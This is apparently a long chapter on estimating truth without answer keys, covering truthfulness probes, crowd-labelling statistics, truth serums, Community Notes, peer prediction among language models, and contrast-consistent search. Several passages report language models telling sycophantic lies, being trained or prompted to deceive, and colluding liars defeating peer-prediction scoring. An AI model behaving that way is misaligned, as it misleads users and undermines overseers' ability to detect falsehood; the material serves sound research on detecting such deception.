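The broadest test so far includes moral statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level.
- Logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C".
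- Fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".
- Ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information", which counts as true because the behaviour is right.

They trained linear probes on one kind at a time, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and checked their main findings on two smaller Llama models and on Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. Probes trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the other four. A probe trained only on examples about triangles and Frodo could therefore tell many right acts from wrong ones. This is the best evidence in this section that a classifier can learn something general from clear cases.

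The same probes failed on sycophantic lies. After the model answered a science or mathematics question, the researchers asked it again, adding that the user had, for example, a PhD in mathematics and believed a different answer was correct. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The probes distinguished these lies from honest answers with an AUROC of about 0.55, little better than guessing.

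The probes did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In that test, a true statement counts as the lie, because the user expects a false one. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked what the user expected should have scored close to 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither reliably.

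Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on every kind of data, including both kinds of lie, and it did well on all of them. So the model contained a direction that separated truth from falsehood in all of these data, but training on ordinary statements hadn't found it. The researchers recommend training on data as varied as possible, and warn that a probe may still miss a new kind of deception because coverage is "never guaranteed".

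Part of the failure comes from the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. In versions of the Llama 70B model without that training, probes trained on four of the five kinds, leaving out ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chatbot version. The extra training seems to make the model represent flattering a user differently from other falsehoods.

Ying and colleagues easily added the missing kind of data because they could compare the model's two answers to the same question. Doing the same for contested claims would require correct labels for them, and training on clear cases was meant to avoid that need.

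### What successful transfer would look like

Suppose a discriminator trained on clear cases gets all of 200 new clear cases right. Both a direct translator and a human simulator would do that, so the result is no evidence about which one the discriminator is. Ten cases in which nearly all the experts were wrong would be much more informative. A direct translator with the relevant information would get most of them right, and a simulator of the experts would get almost none.

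Old scientific disputes could supply such cases. A researcher might train a language model only on texts written before 1950, fit a probe to statements that geologists of the time rightly regarded as settled, and then test it on the claim that continents move. The matching fossils and coastlines that Wegener had cited were already in print, so the model could have learned both the evidence and the profession's rejection of it. The cut-off is needed because a present-day model's training data includes the outcome of the dispute, so it would pass the test by simulating a modern geologist. The test would also need many such disputes, including some in which the unpopular theory was wrong, since otherwise a probe could pass by always favoring the minority view.

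Among the experiments above, the weak-to-strong ones come closest to a test on contested cases, because the students were often right when their teachers were wrong. But the teachers were small models, and the students had been trained on texts by people who knew the answers. The probes' success with the five kinds of truth is further from such a test, because the researchers labelled acts as ethical if people generally recognise them as ethical, so the labels couldn't separate what is right from what is generally thought right.

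Vague words such as "hateful" raise a different problem. A classifier trained on posts that everyone calls hateful and posts that everyone calls harmless will still draw a line somewhere between them. Many lines would separate the clear posts equally well, and there may be no correct one.

A moral version of the geology test would need past cases in which most people were wrong about right and wrong. In 1700, for example, many educated Europeans accepted slavery. Suppose a model were trained only on texts from that time, and a probe were fitted to uncontroversial acts of kindness and cruelty. If the probe marked slavery as wrong, a moral realist could reasonably be impressed, but a relativist could reply that it had only predicted a later opinion. There is no later opinion yet against which to check a probe's score for the doctor's lie to the widower. A probe trained on honest witnesses and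 kept promises would give that lie some score, but lies told out of kindness may be as unlike those examples as the sycophantic lies were unlike statements about triangles.

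## Estimating truth from the agreement of judges without an answer key

Even a classifier trained only on clear cases needs some correct labels. If several judges make their mistakes independently, statisticians can estimate how accurate each judge is without any labels, using only the rates at which the judges agree with each other.

### Three judges and no answers

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each judge whether the same 10,000 claims are true or false. Anna is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carla 70%, and each is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. An observer sees their verdicts but doesn't know the correct answers or how accurate each judge is.

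Anna and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, this happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the claims. The general rule is simpler in terms of a judge's edge over guessing,

e = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Anna's edge is 0.8, Ben's is 0.6 and Carla's is 0.4. For any pair of judges,

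2 × agreement − 1 = e₁ × e₂.

| Pair | How often they agree | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Anna and Carla | 66% | 0.32 |
| Ben and Carla | 62% | 0.24 |

The observer can calculate each judge's accuracy from how often each pair agrees. Multiplying the two products that include Anna and dividing by the one that doesn't gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of Anna's edge. So her edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Carla.

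But 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. If Anna were right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Carla 30%, they would agree exactly as often, because reversing every verdict doesn't change who agrees with whom. So the observer has to assume that the judges are better than guessing, which is safe for ordinary claims but may itself be in dispute for contested ones. If three judges are each right on only 40% of a set of contested claims, each pair will agree on 52%, and the method will estimate each judge's accuracy at 60%.

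The observer can also use the accuracies to combine the verdicts. If true and false claims are equally common, each judge's verdict should be weighted in proportion to log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better judge therefore outweighs five of the others together, even though the five would win a majority vote.

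### The Dawid-Skene method

Real judges are seldom equally accurate on both kinds of case. A cautious doctor may catch nearly every illness but also diagnose many healthy people as ill. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed this problem in medical records, where the patient's true condition may be unknown, by giving each judge a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists had graded the same patients' fitness for an operation.

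The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the judges:

1. Guess the correct verdict on each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each judge makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each verdict is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure may end at a poor solution if its first guess is bad. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) proved that it gives nearly the best possible estimates if the first guess comes from a good calculation based on the judges' agreement. For two labels and judges like Anna, that calculation is the one above. To handle reversed verdicts, they assumed that the judges are better than guessing on average, and flipped all the estimates if they came out otherwise.

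They then tried the method on five sets of labels from online workers. Each set had an answer key, which they used only to count mistakes.

| Task | Workers | Errors of majority vote | Errors of the Dawid-Skene method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 39 | 24.1% | 10.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 164 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Judging the quality of documents | 762 | 34.9% | 29.8% |
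| Identifying breeds of dog | 52 | 19.6% | 16.9% |
| Judging the relevance of search results | 177 | 26.9% | 15.9% |

The improvement on birds is impressive because the computer had no information about birds except the workers' verdicts. But the gain depends on how well the model describes the workers. One rival method that used no answer key got 39.8% of the sentence questions wrong, nearly four times as many as a majority vote, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that its assumptions were too idealised for real data.

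Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that each item has one correct label. If 60 people call a joke toxic and 40 don't, the model must treat one group as mistaken. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that this assumption conflicts with training a classifier to predict the whole spread of human answers. It adds, fairly, that someone who believes each item has a true label would say the model is working as intended.

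### When two judges share their errors

Suppose that Ben and Carla get their news from the same website. Ben is still right 80% of the time and Carla 70%, but they now tend to be wrong about the same claims. They are both wrong on 12.5% of claims and agree on 75%, compared with 6% and 62% if their mistakes were independent. Anna's mistakes remain independent of theirs.

The observer, who doesn't know about the website, does the same sums with 0.50 in place of 0.24.

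| Judge | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 78% |
| Ben | 80% | 93% |
| Carla | 70% | 79% |

The method now ranks Anna, the best judge, last, because it treats Ben and Carla's extra agreement as a sign that both are accurate. It also gives the judges the wrong weights. Ben's is 2.63, more than Anna's and Carla's together (2.57), so the combined verdict always matches Ben's and is right 80% of the time, less often than Anna's.

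The observer couldn't tell from the three agreement rates that the judges aren't independent, because three accuracies can nearly always be found that explain three rates. A fourth judge, David, would help, because there would then be six rates and only four accuracies to explain them. The figure for Anna and Ben times the figure for Carla and David should equal the figure for Anna and Carla times the figure for Ben and David. If the two products differ, some of the judges aren't independent.

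This check doesn't catch an error that all the judges share. Suppose many geologists in 1950 had judged a list of claims about moving continents, and each had given the profession's usual answer apart from occasional independent slips. Their agreement rates would pass the check, but the method's accuracy estimates would measure only how reliably each geologist repeated the profession's opinion.

An and Dasgupta (2024), in *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method*, found that when judges violate the model's assumptions, its estimates need not approach the truth even with unlimited data. They studied a safer alternative that needs some known answers. It starts from rough estimates of each judge's accuracy, perhaps from a few labelled examples, and then chooses the verdicts that perform best in the worst case consistent with those estimates.

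Judges' errors are especially unlikely to be independent when the judges are language models, since they learn from much of the same text. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Researchers still often use such models as judges. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to the verdicts of just two, assuming that their errors were independent. The rate at which two judges agree can't show which is better, so the researchers also used 400 examples labelled by people to anchor the estimates.

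### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have studied the same question as a problem about witnesses. C. I. Lewis observed in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable, even though none of them should be believed alone.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robber escaped in a green van. Each witness will report a green van with probability 0.6 if there was one and 0.3 if there wasn't, so each independent report doubles the odds. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 1,024, from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. If nine of the witnesses are only repeating what the tenth told them, the odds double once, to a probability of 2%. And if the witnesses would be just as likely to report a green van whether or not there was one, their agreement is no evidence, however many there are. So the argument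 works only if the witnesses are independent and each has at least a little credibility.

Some philosophers, called coherentists, hold that people's beliefs are justified by fitting together. Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, describes two standard objections. A system of beliefs might fit together perfectly without having any connection to the world, and for any coherent system there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. A good novel, for example, can be as coherent as a good history book. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience.

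Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two stories is the more probable, everything else being equal. An example with three witnesses shows why. Each reports one part of a story, such as that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the right kind of gun, and that he deposited a large sum in the bank the next day. Before anyone testifies, two such stories have the following chances.

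| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts are true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one part is false | 20% | 10% |
| Exactly two parts are false | 10% | 70% |
| All three parts are false | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the whole story is true after good witnesses confirm it | 82% | 85% |
| Chance after poor witnesses confirm it | 33% | 30% |

In this example, a good witness is ten times as likely to report something if it is true as if it is false, and a poor witness only twice as likely. Story B is more probable than story A if the witnesses are good, and less probable if they are poor. A measure of coherence based only on the stories must rank them the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

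Agreement can still be useful despite these results, but inferring truth from it requires information about the witnesses that their story doesn't contain.

### Paying people to agree

Paying judges may also make them stop judging independently. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) describes hypothetical workers who translate words for a client who doesn't know the language. The client keeps the workers who agree with the others. A common prejudice is that words that sound alike mean the same, so that the Spanish "embarazada" means "embarrassed". Bilingual workers know it means "pregnant", but if they expect most of the others to answer "embarrassed", they will do better by giving the same answer.

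Della Penna and Reid proved that no method that identifies informed workers only from their agreement can rule out that they merely share a prejudice. Suppose that all the workers in one town are informed and honest, while those in another all report a prejudice that happens to produce exactly the same answers. The method receives the same data from both towns, so it must accept both groups or reject both. UMA fines Polymarket's judges for minority votes, which gives them a reason to conform to the majority even when the majority is prejudiced.

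In their model, a small number of questions with known answers is enough to fix this, because workers who report the prejudice will get those questions wrong. This helps less with contested claims, because the known answers would have to come from clear cases, and a worker could answer those honestly and still follow the crowd on the rest.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, found a way to reward honest answers instead of conformity. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), he proposed asking people for their own answer and also for a prediction of how other people will answer. A person's answer then earns

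log(share of people who gave that answer / average share that people predicted),

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

The scheme works because people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. Someone who loves sardines can treat their own taste as evidence of other people's, so they will usually expect sardines to be more popular than a sardine-hater would. They will therefore expect others to underestimate how many people love sardines, which gives "I love sardines" the highest expected score. Prelec proved that if everyone reasons from the same starting assumptions and the others answer honestly, a person's best strategy is to answer honestly too. This gives people a reason to reveal what they think, even about something like the doctor's lie to the widower, but their opinions may still be wrong.

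Thirteen years later, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two questions to look for the correct answer. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to RetailWire, only a third of a group of MIT students gave the right answer, and on average the students expected 23% to do so. "No" was therefore more popular than the students had predicted. The researchers call such an answer "surprisingly popular", and their rule is to choose it.

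When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know why others will wrongly say yes, whereas those who say yes don't realize there is a catch. Asking people how confident they are doesn't reveal this difference. Prelec and colleagues proved this with a model of two questions, in which voters know how many people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and how many would if it weren't, but not which is the case.

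| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, before voting, that it is the capital | 58% | 33% |
| People who would say yes if it were | 95% | 67% |
| People who would say yes if it weren't | 67% | 17% |
| **People who do say yes** | **67%** | **67%** |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of how many will say yes | 81% | 42% |
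| Correct answer | no | yes |

The votes and the confidence are the same for both questions, so no method that uses only these can get both right. But the predictions differ. "Yes" gets fewer votes than people predicted for Philadelphia and more for Columbia, and the surprisingly popular answer is correct both times.

Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most people had predicted a fairly even split. The questions also included skin lesions, which dermatologists judged to be benign or malignant, and the prices of paintings. Most art professionals guess that an unfamiliar painting is cheap, because most paintings are. For a painting worth $100,000, a majority of them correctly judged that it was worth more than $30,000 only about 10% of the time. Under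 the rule, a quarter of the votes was in effect enough to call a painting expensive.

Prelec and colleagues also recommend the rule for legal and historical disputes and for questions of artistic merit, where nobody can check the answer. This use is riskier because the rule favours a minority who know they are a minority, which may describe people who believe in a hoax as well as people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose that 10% of people believe the moon landings were faked and expect 20% of others to agree, while everyone else expects 3%. The average prediction is 4.7%, so "faked" is surprisingly popular. The theorem doesn't apply here, since it assumes that all the voters interpret the evidence in the same way. That assumption is often false in contested cases, and nobody can tell from the votes whether the minority is well informed or mistaken.

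The rule has had more modest success with predictions. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared it with other ways of combining people's forecasts.

| Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight's statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, American football | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
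| Students with the best test scores, American football | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Online workers, 2018 US elections | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Workers with the best test scores, 2018 US elections | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball enthusiasts, basketball | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The differences between the rule and a majority vote are small enough to be due to chance. The rule did best with forecasters who had shown their knowledge on a quiz, which had an answer key. Among people who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule got 71.8% of the elections right and a majority vote got 77.3%.

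### Community Notes

The social network X uses agreement between people who usually disagree. Its users can write a note that corrects or adds context to a post, and other users rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful (1, 0.5 or 0). In *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper about an early version, Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the formula that predicts how user u will rate note n:

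predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall average, and i_u is how generously the user rates. The viewpoints of the user and the note are f_u and f_n, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they conflict. What remains, i_n, is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint.

A program looks for the values that best predict all the ratings, with penalties for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint when it can. It infers the viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without labels for which users are on the left or right, and in the United States they correspond roughly to politics. In the version that X published, a note normally needed an i_n of about 0.40 before everyone could see it.

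Suppose two notes each receive 100 ratings, 95 of them "helpful". The first note's 95 "helpful" ratings all come from one camp, and the other five ratings come from the other camp. The second note has 50 raters from each camp, and about 95% of each camp rated it helpful. A majority vote would treat the two notes alike. But if μ is 0.5, the viewpoints of the camps are 1 and −1, and we ignore the penalties, then the first note has f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0, so X doesn't show it. The second has f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.45, so X shows it.

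This is a sensible response to the problem of Ben and Carla. People in the same camp tend to share errors, so the formula largely discounts their agreement. People from opposite camps err more independently, but they can still share errors that have nothing to do with politics. For example, raters from both parties would probably have voted down a correct note about the Monty Hall puzzle.

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024 that, of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97.5% were entirely accurate. But X never shows most of the notes that people write. In the same year the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which users had proposed accurate notes, and found that X wasn't showing those notes on 209 of them. Some may have appeared later,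 and the group relied on its own judgment of what was misleading. Still, we should expect false negatives like these, because the formula treats even an accurate note as partisan if one camp rejects it. So Community Notes is of little help in judging a claim for as long as the claim divides the two camps.

### Peer prediction among language models

Prelec's truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied the idea to language models, to evaluate and train models too capable for any available judge to grade.

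Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to give the answer it gave. The expert does this once without help and once after seeing the answer of another participant (the source). The source's score is

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

added up over all targets and experts. If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the source earns log 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The idea is that a participant who understands a problem can help the expert predict even the wrong answers, much as a good maths teacher can guess which mistakes the class will make.

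Qiu and colleagues proved that if all participants and experts share a prior, then answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect a higher score by changing its answers while the others stay honest. Sharing a prior means that they all start with the same view of how likely each combination of answers is, and differ only in their private information about the question. Qiu and colleagues also proved that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score, because the expected score in equilibrium measures how much information the participants' answers carry about each other, and distorting an answer can't add information.

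Distorting an answer doesn't always remove information, though. If every participant swapped "true" and "false" and the expert knew it, the answers would carry as much information as before and earn the same scores. This is the ambiguity that made Anna's accuracy either 90% or 10%. "Honest" here means that a model reports what it believes, so if all the models believe the same falsehood, reporting it is honest.

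The researchers called the shared prior the biggest barrier to using the method, since people have different experiences and models have different training data. Their second theorem allows the priors to differ, within limits. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts and their priors are all random draws from the same population.

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, all with known answers that the method never received. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert model had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it helped correct. Training on grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

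The researchers also tested whether the scores could separate honest participants from ones instructed to write false but convincing answers. A model that graded the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked even when the difference was more than a hundredfold, and it generally improved as the gap widened. The researchers compare the expert to a juror. A juror who doesn't understand the case must rely on the witnesses, so an honest witness helps a great deal and a lying one does a lot of damage, whereas a juror who understands the case hardly needs them. The same pattern held for a model that had learned to mislead from training on approval rather than from instructions.

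A stronger expert can do much worse. For answers from four small models, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The method therefore depends on choosing the right expert, and the researchers suggest trying several on tasks with known answers.

The method also has trouble when half or more of the participants lie. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover a participant that lies alone but not a group that lies together.

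Results also varied by subject. The correlation between the models' average scores and their accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In a related test, honest answers were easier to tell from deceptive ones in scientific subjects. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this is because priors differ less in science and technology. They haven't tested this explanation, but if it is right, the method will work worst on the questions that divide people most.

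## Searching a language model for truth without labels

Peer prediction needs several models that answer the same question. In other label-free methods, researchers look for truth in a single language model's activations or in how well its answers fit together. They hope that a model trained on a vast amount of text has learned to represent which statements are true, and that they can find this representation without labels.

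A search like this could find the truth, the model's opinion, or a salient feature, meaning a property that the model represents strongly and that may have nothing to do with truth. For the statement "391 is a prime number", the truth is that 391 isn't prime. A small model's own calculations might favour the verdict that it is, and that verdict would be the model's opinion. A salient feature might be whether the statement agrees with an expert quoted beside it. On easy questions the three often coincide, so high accuracy there doesn't establish which one a method has found.

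### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). The method relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

The researchers first turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last word of each. One of the texts is true, but the method doesn't use information about which one.

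The two sets of activations differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one activation averages 10 after "Yes" and 2 after "No". If it is 11 after "Yes" and 1 after "No" for the question about mammals, subtracting the averages gives 1 and −1. If it is 9 and 3 for "Are cats reptiles?", the results are −1 and 1. The true text now has the higher number in both pairs, whichever word it ends in.

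A linear probe then turns each text's activations into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average of this loss:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability p⁺ of 0.9 and "No" a probability p⁻ of 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, because the two probabilities add up to slightly more than 1. The second is 0.2², or 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that always returned 0.5 would have zero loss without the second term, and one that always returned 0 would have zero loss without the first. To answer the question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, so the answer is "yes".

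A probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would also have a loss of 0.05. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which uses a little information from the correct answers. They also pointed out that conjunctions could identify the true group in principle. Joining a statement from each group with "and" makes a false statement, so the group it falls into is the false one.

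"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions and left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of those sets. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, even after an adjustment that made the two answers equally common. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. All of these models are much weaker than current ones, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

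Another of their tests is closer to what people want from such a method. They put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which leads some models to imitate the mistakes. The accuracy of one model's written answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

### Why the loss can't pick out truth

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would meet CCS's consistency requirement. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can meet it.

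Choose any feature, such as whether the question contains the letter z. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss has two terms:

- Consistency: (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
- Confidence: one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

The loss is a sum of squares, so it can't be less than zero, and no probe has a lower loss than this one. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h, where h is 1 if the question contains a z and 0 if it doesn't. The probe therefore answers "yes" to every question with a z in it and "no" to "Are cats mammals?", yet its loss is as low as that of a probe that is always right. The same proof works for any property that each question either has or lacks.

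A real probe can only approach this minimum, because its outputs are strictly between 0 and 1. It can also use only features that the model's activations represent, and these may not include the letter z. The theorem describes which solutions the loss permits and does not predict which one training will find.

Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for uncertain probes. For the probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2, replacing each probability with its complement, 0.1 and 0.8, changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The original loss also changes, from 0.05 to 0.02, but only because it rewards probabilities near 0 and not those near 1. They saw no reason for this bias and corrected it by using the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the second term. The corrected loss is 0.02 for both probes. Reversing a probe's answers to any set of questions leaves the corrected loss unchanged, so what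 CCS finds must depend on something other than this loss.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

CCS seems to find whichever feature is most salient. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. They compared CCS with two simpler label-free methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other method sorts the activations into two clusters.

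Without the added words, all three methods separated positive from negative reviews well. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the methods mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The researchers ran CCS 50 times from different random starting weights, and many of the probes predicted the added word perfectly. Probes trained on correct labels still worked, so the activations contained the information about the reviews, but the label-free methods had found a more salient feature.

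Real datasets are unlikely to look like this, so the next experiment added an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion as her view of each review. All the methods now predicted Alice's view rather than whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues mention two possible explanations. The probes may have represented what Alice believed, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

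In a third experiment, Alice was an anti-capitalist who sorted texts by topic but deliberately gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. The prompt gave examples of her habit but not her answer to the question at hand. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. The two simpler methods usually gave the correct answers, so this effect is weaker evidence of a general problem than the effect of explicit opinions. Another model, trained to follow instructions, clearly followed Alice's stated opinion only after the prompt repeated it several times.

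Even ordinary changes in a prompt's wording affected accuracy. The methods did better on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. The researchers could tell which prompt was better only because they had the correct answers. On a disputed question, an engineer would have no principled way to choose between the prompts.

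CCS and PCA also gave similar answers, although PCA uses the contrast pairs without requiring logical consistency. In one analysis of the original experiments, PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. So CCS's performance probably came mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency requirement. Both methods find a salient feature, which is often truth on a tidy set of questions, but neither method ensures that it is.

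Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different groups believe, including political parties, religions and followers of various superstitions. An astrologer who believes that Mars affects people's tempers will also reject the claim that it doesn't, so requiring more consistency would rule out "Banana" but not the astrologer's beliefs. This is the human-simulator problem again, even though the method uses no human labels.

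### Internal coherence maximization

True labels have more structure than a rule about negation can capture. Someone who has seen fifty maths solutions, each correctly marked right or wrong, can usually work out what the marks mean and mark the next one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a model label a set of examples and searches for the labels that fit together best.

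The score for a set of labels has two parts, one of which is mutual predictability. To measure it, the researchers hide one label, put all the other labelled examples in the prompt, and record the probability the model gives to the hidden label. They do this for every label and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose there are four labels, and the model gives each a probability of 0.9 when it has the other three. The total is 4 × log 0.9, or −0.42. If someone flips one label, the model might give only 0.1 to that label and 0.8 to each of the others, because the pattern is less clear. The total then falls to log 0.1 + 3 × log 0.8, or −2.97.

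Marking every example "true" is also a clear pattern, and it would score well. The second part of the score therefore subtracts a point for every contradiction, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked "true", or reply A marked as better than B and B as better than A. The full score is

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α is 50 at first, though the researchers sometimes lowered it to speed up the search.

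A thousand examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM searches among them like this:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Choose another example, or sometimes one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this contradicts an earlier label, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the best score.
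4. Keep the result if the full score rises. If it falls, keep the result anyway with a probability that shrinks as the fall gets larger and the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

The search sometimes accepts a worse score so that it can escape a set of labels that no single change would improve. With the researchers' settings, a change that lowers the score by one point has a 90% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 46% chance at the thousandth. Step 3 matters because it lets one correct new label overturn an old wrong one. Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

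The researchers then prompted or trained Llama 3 models with ICM's labels and tested them on new examples. For comparison, they did the same with labels from an answer key or, for chatbot replies, from crowdworkers.

| Task | Key or crowdworkers | ICM's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
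| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

On the first two tasks, ICM's labels were nearly as useful as correct ones. The test's answer key for the chatbot replies was a majority vote of four people, so the 68% measures agreement with human preferences.

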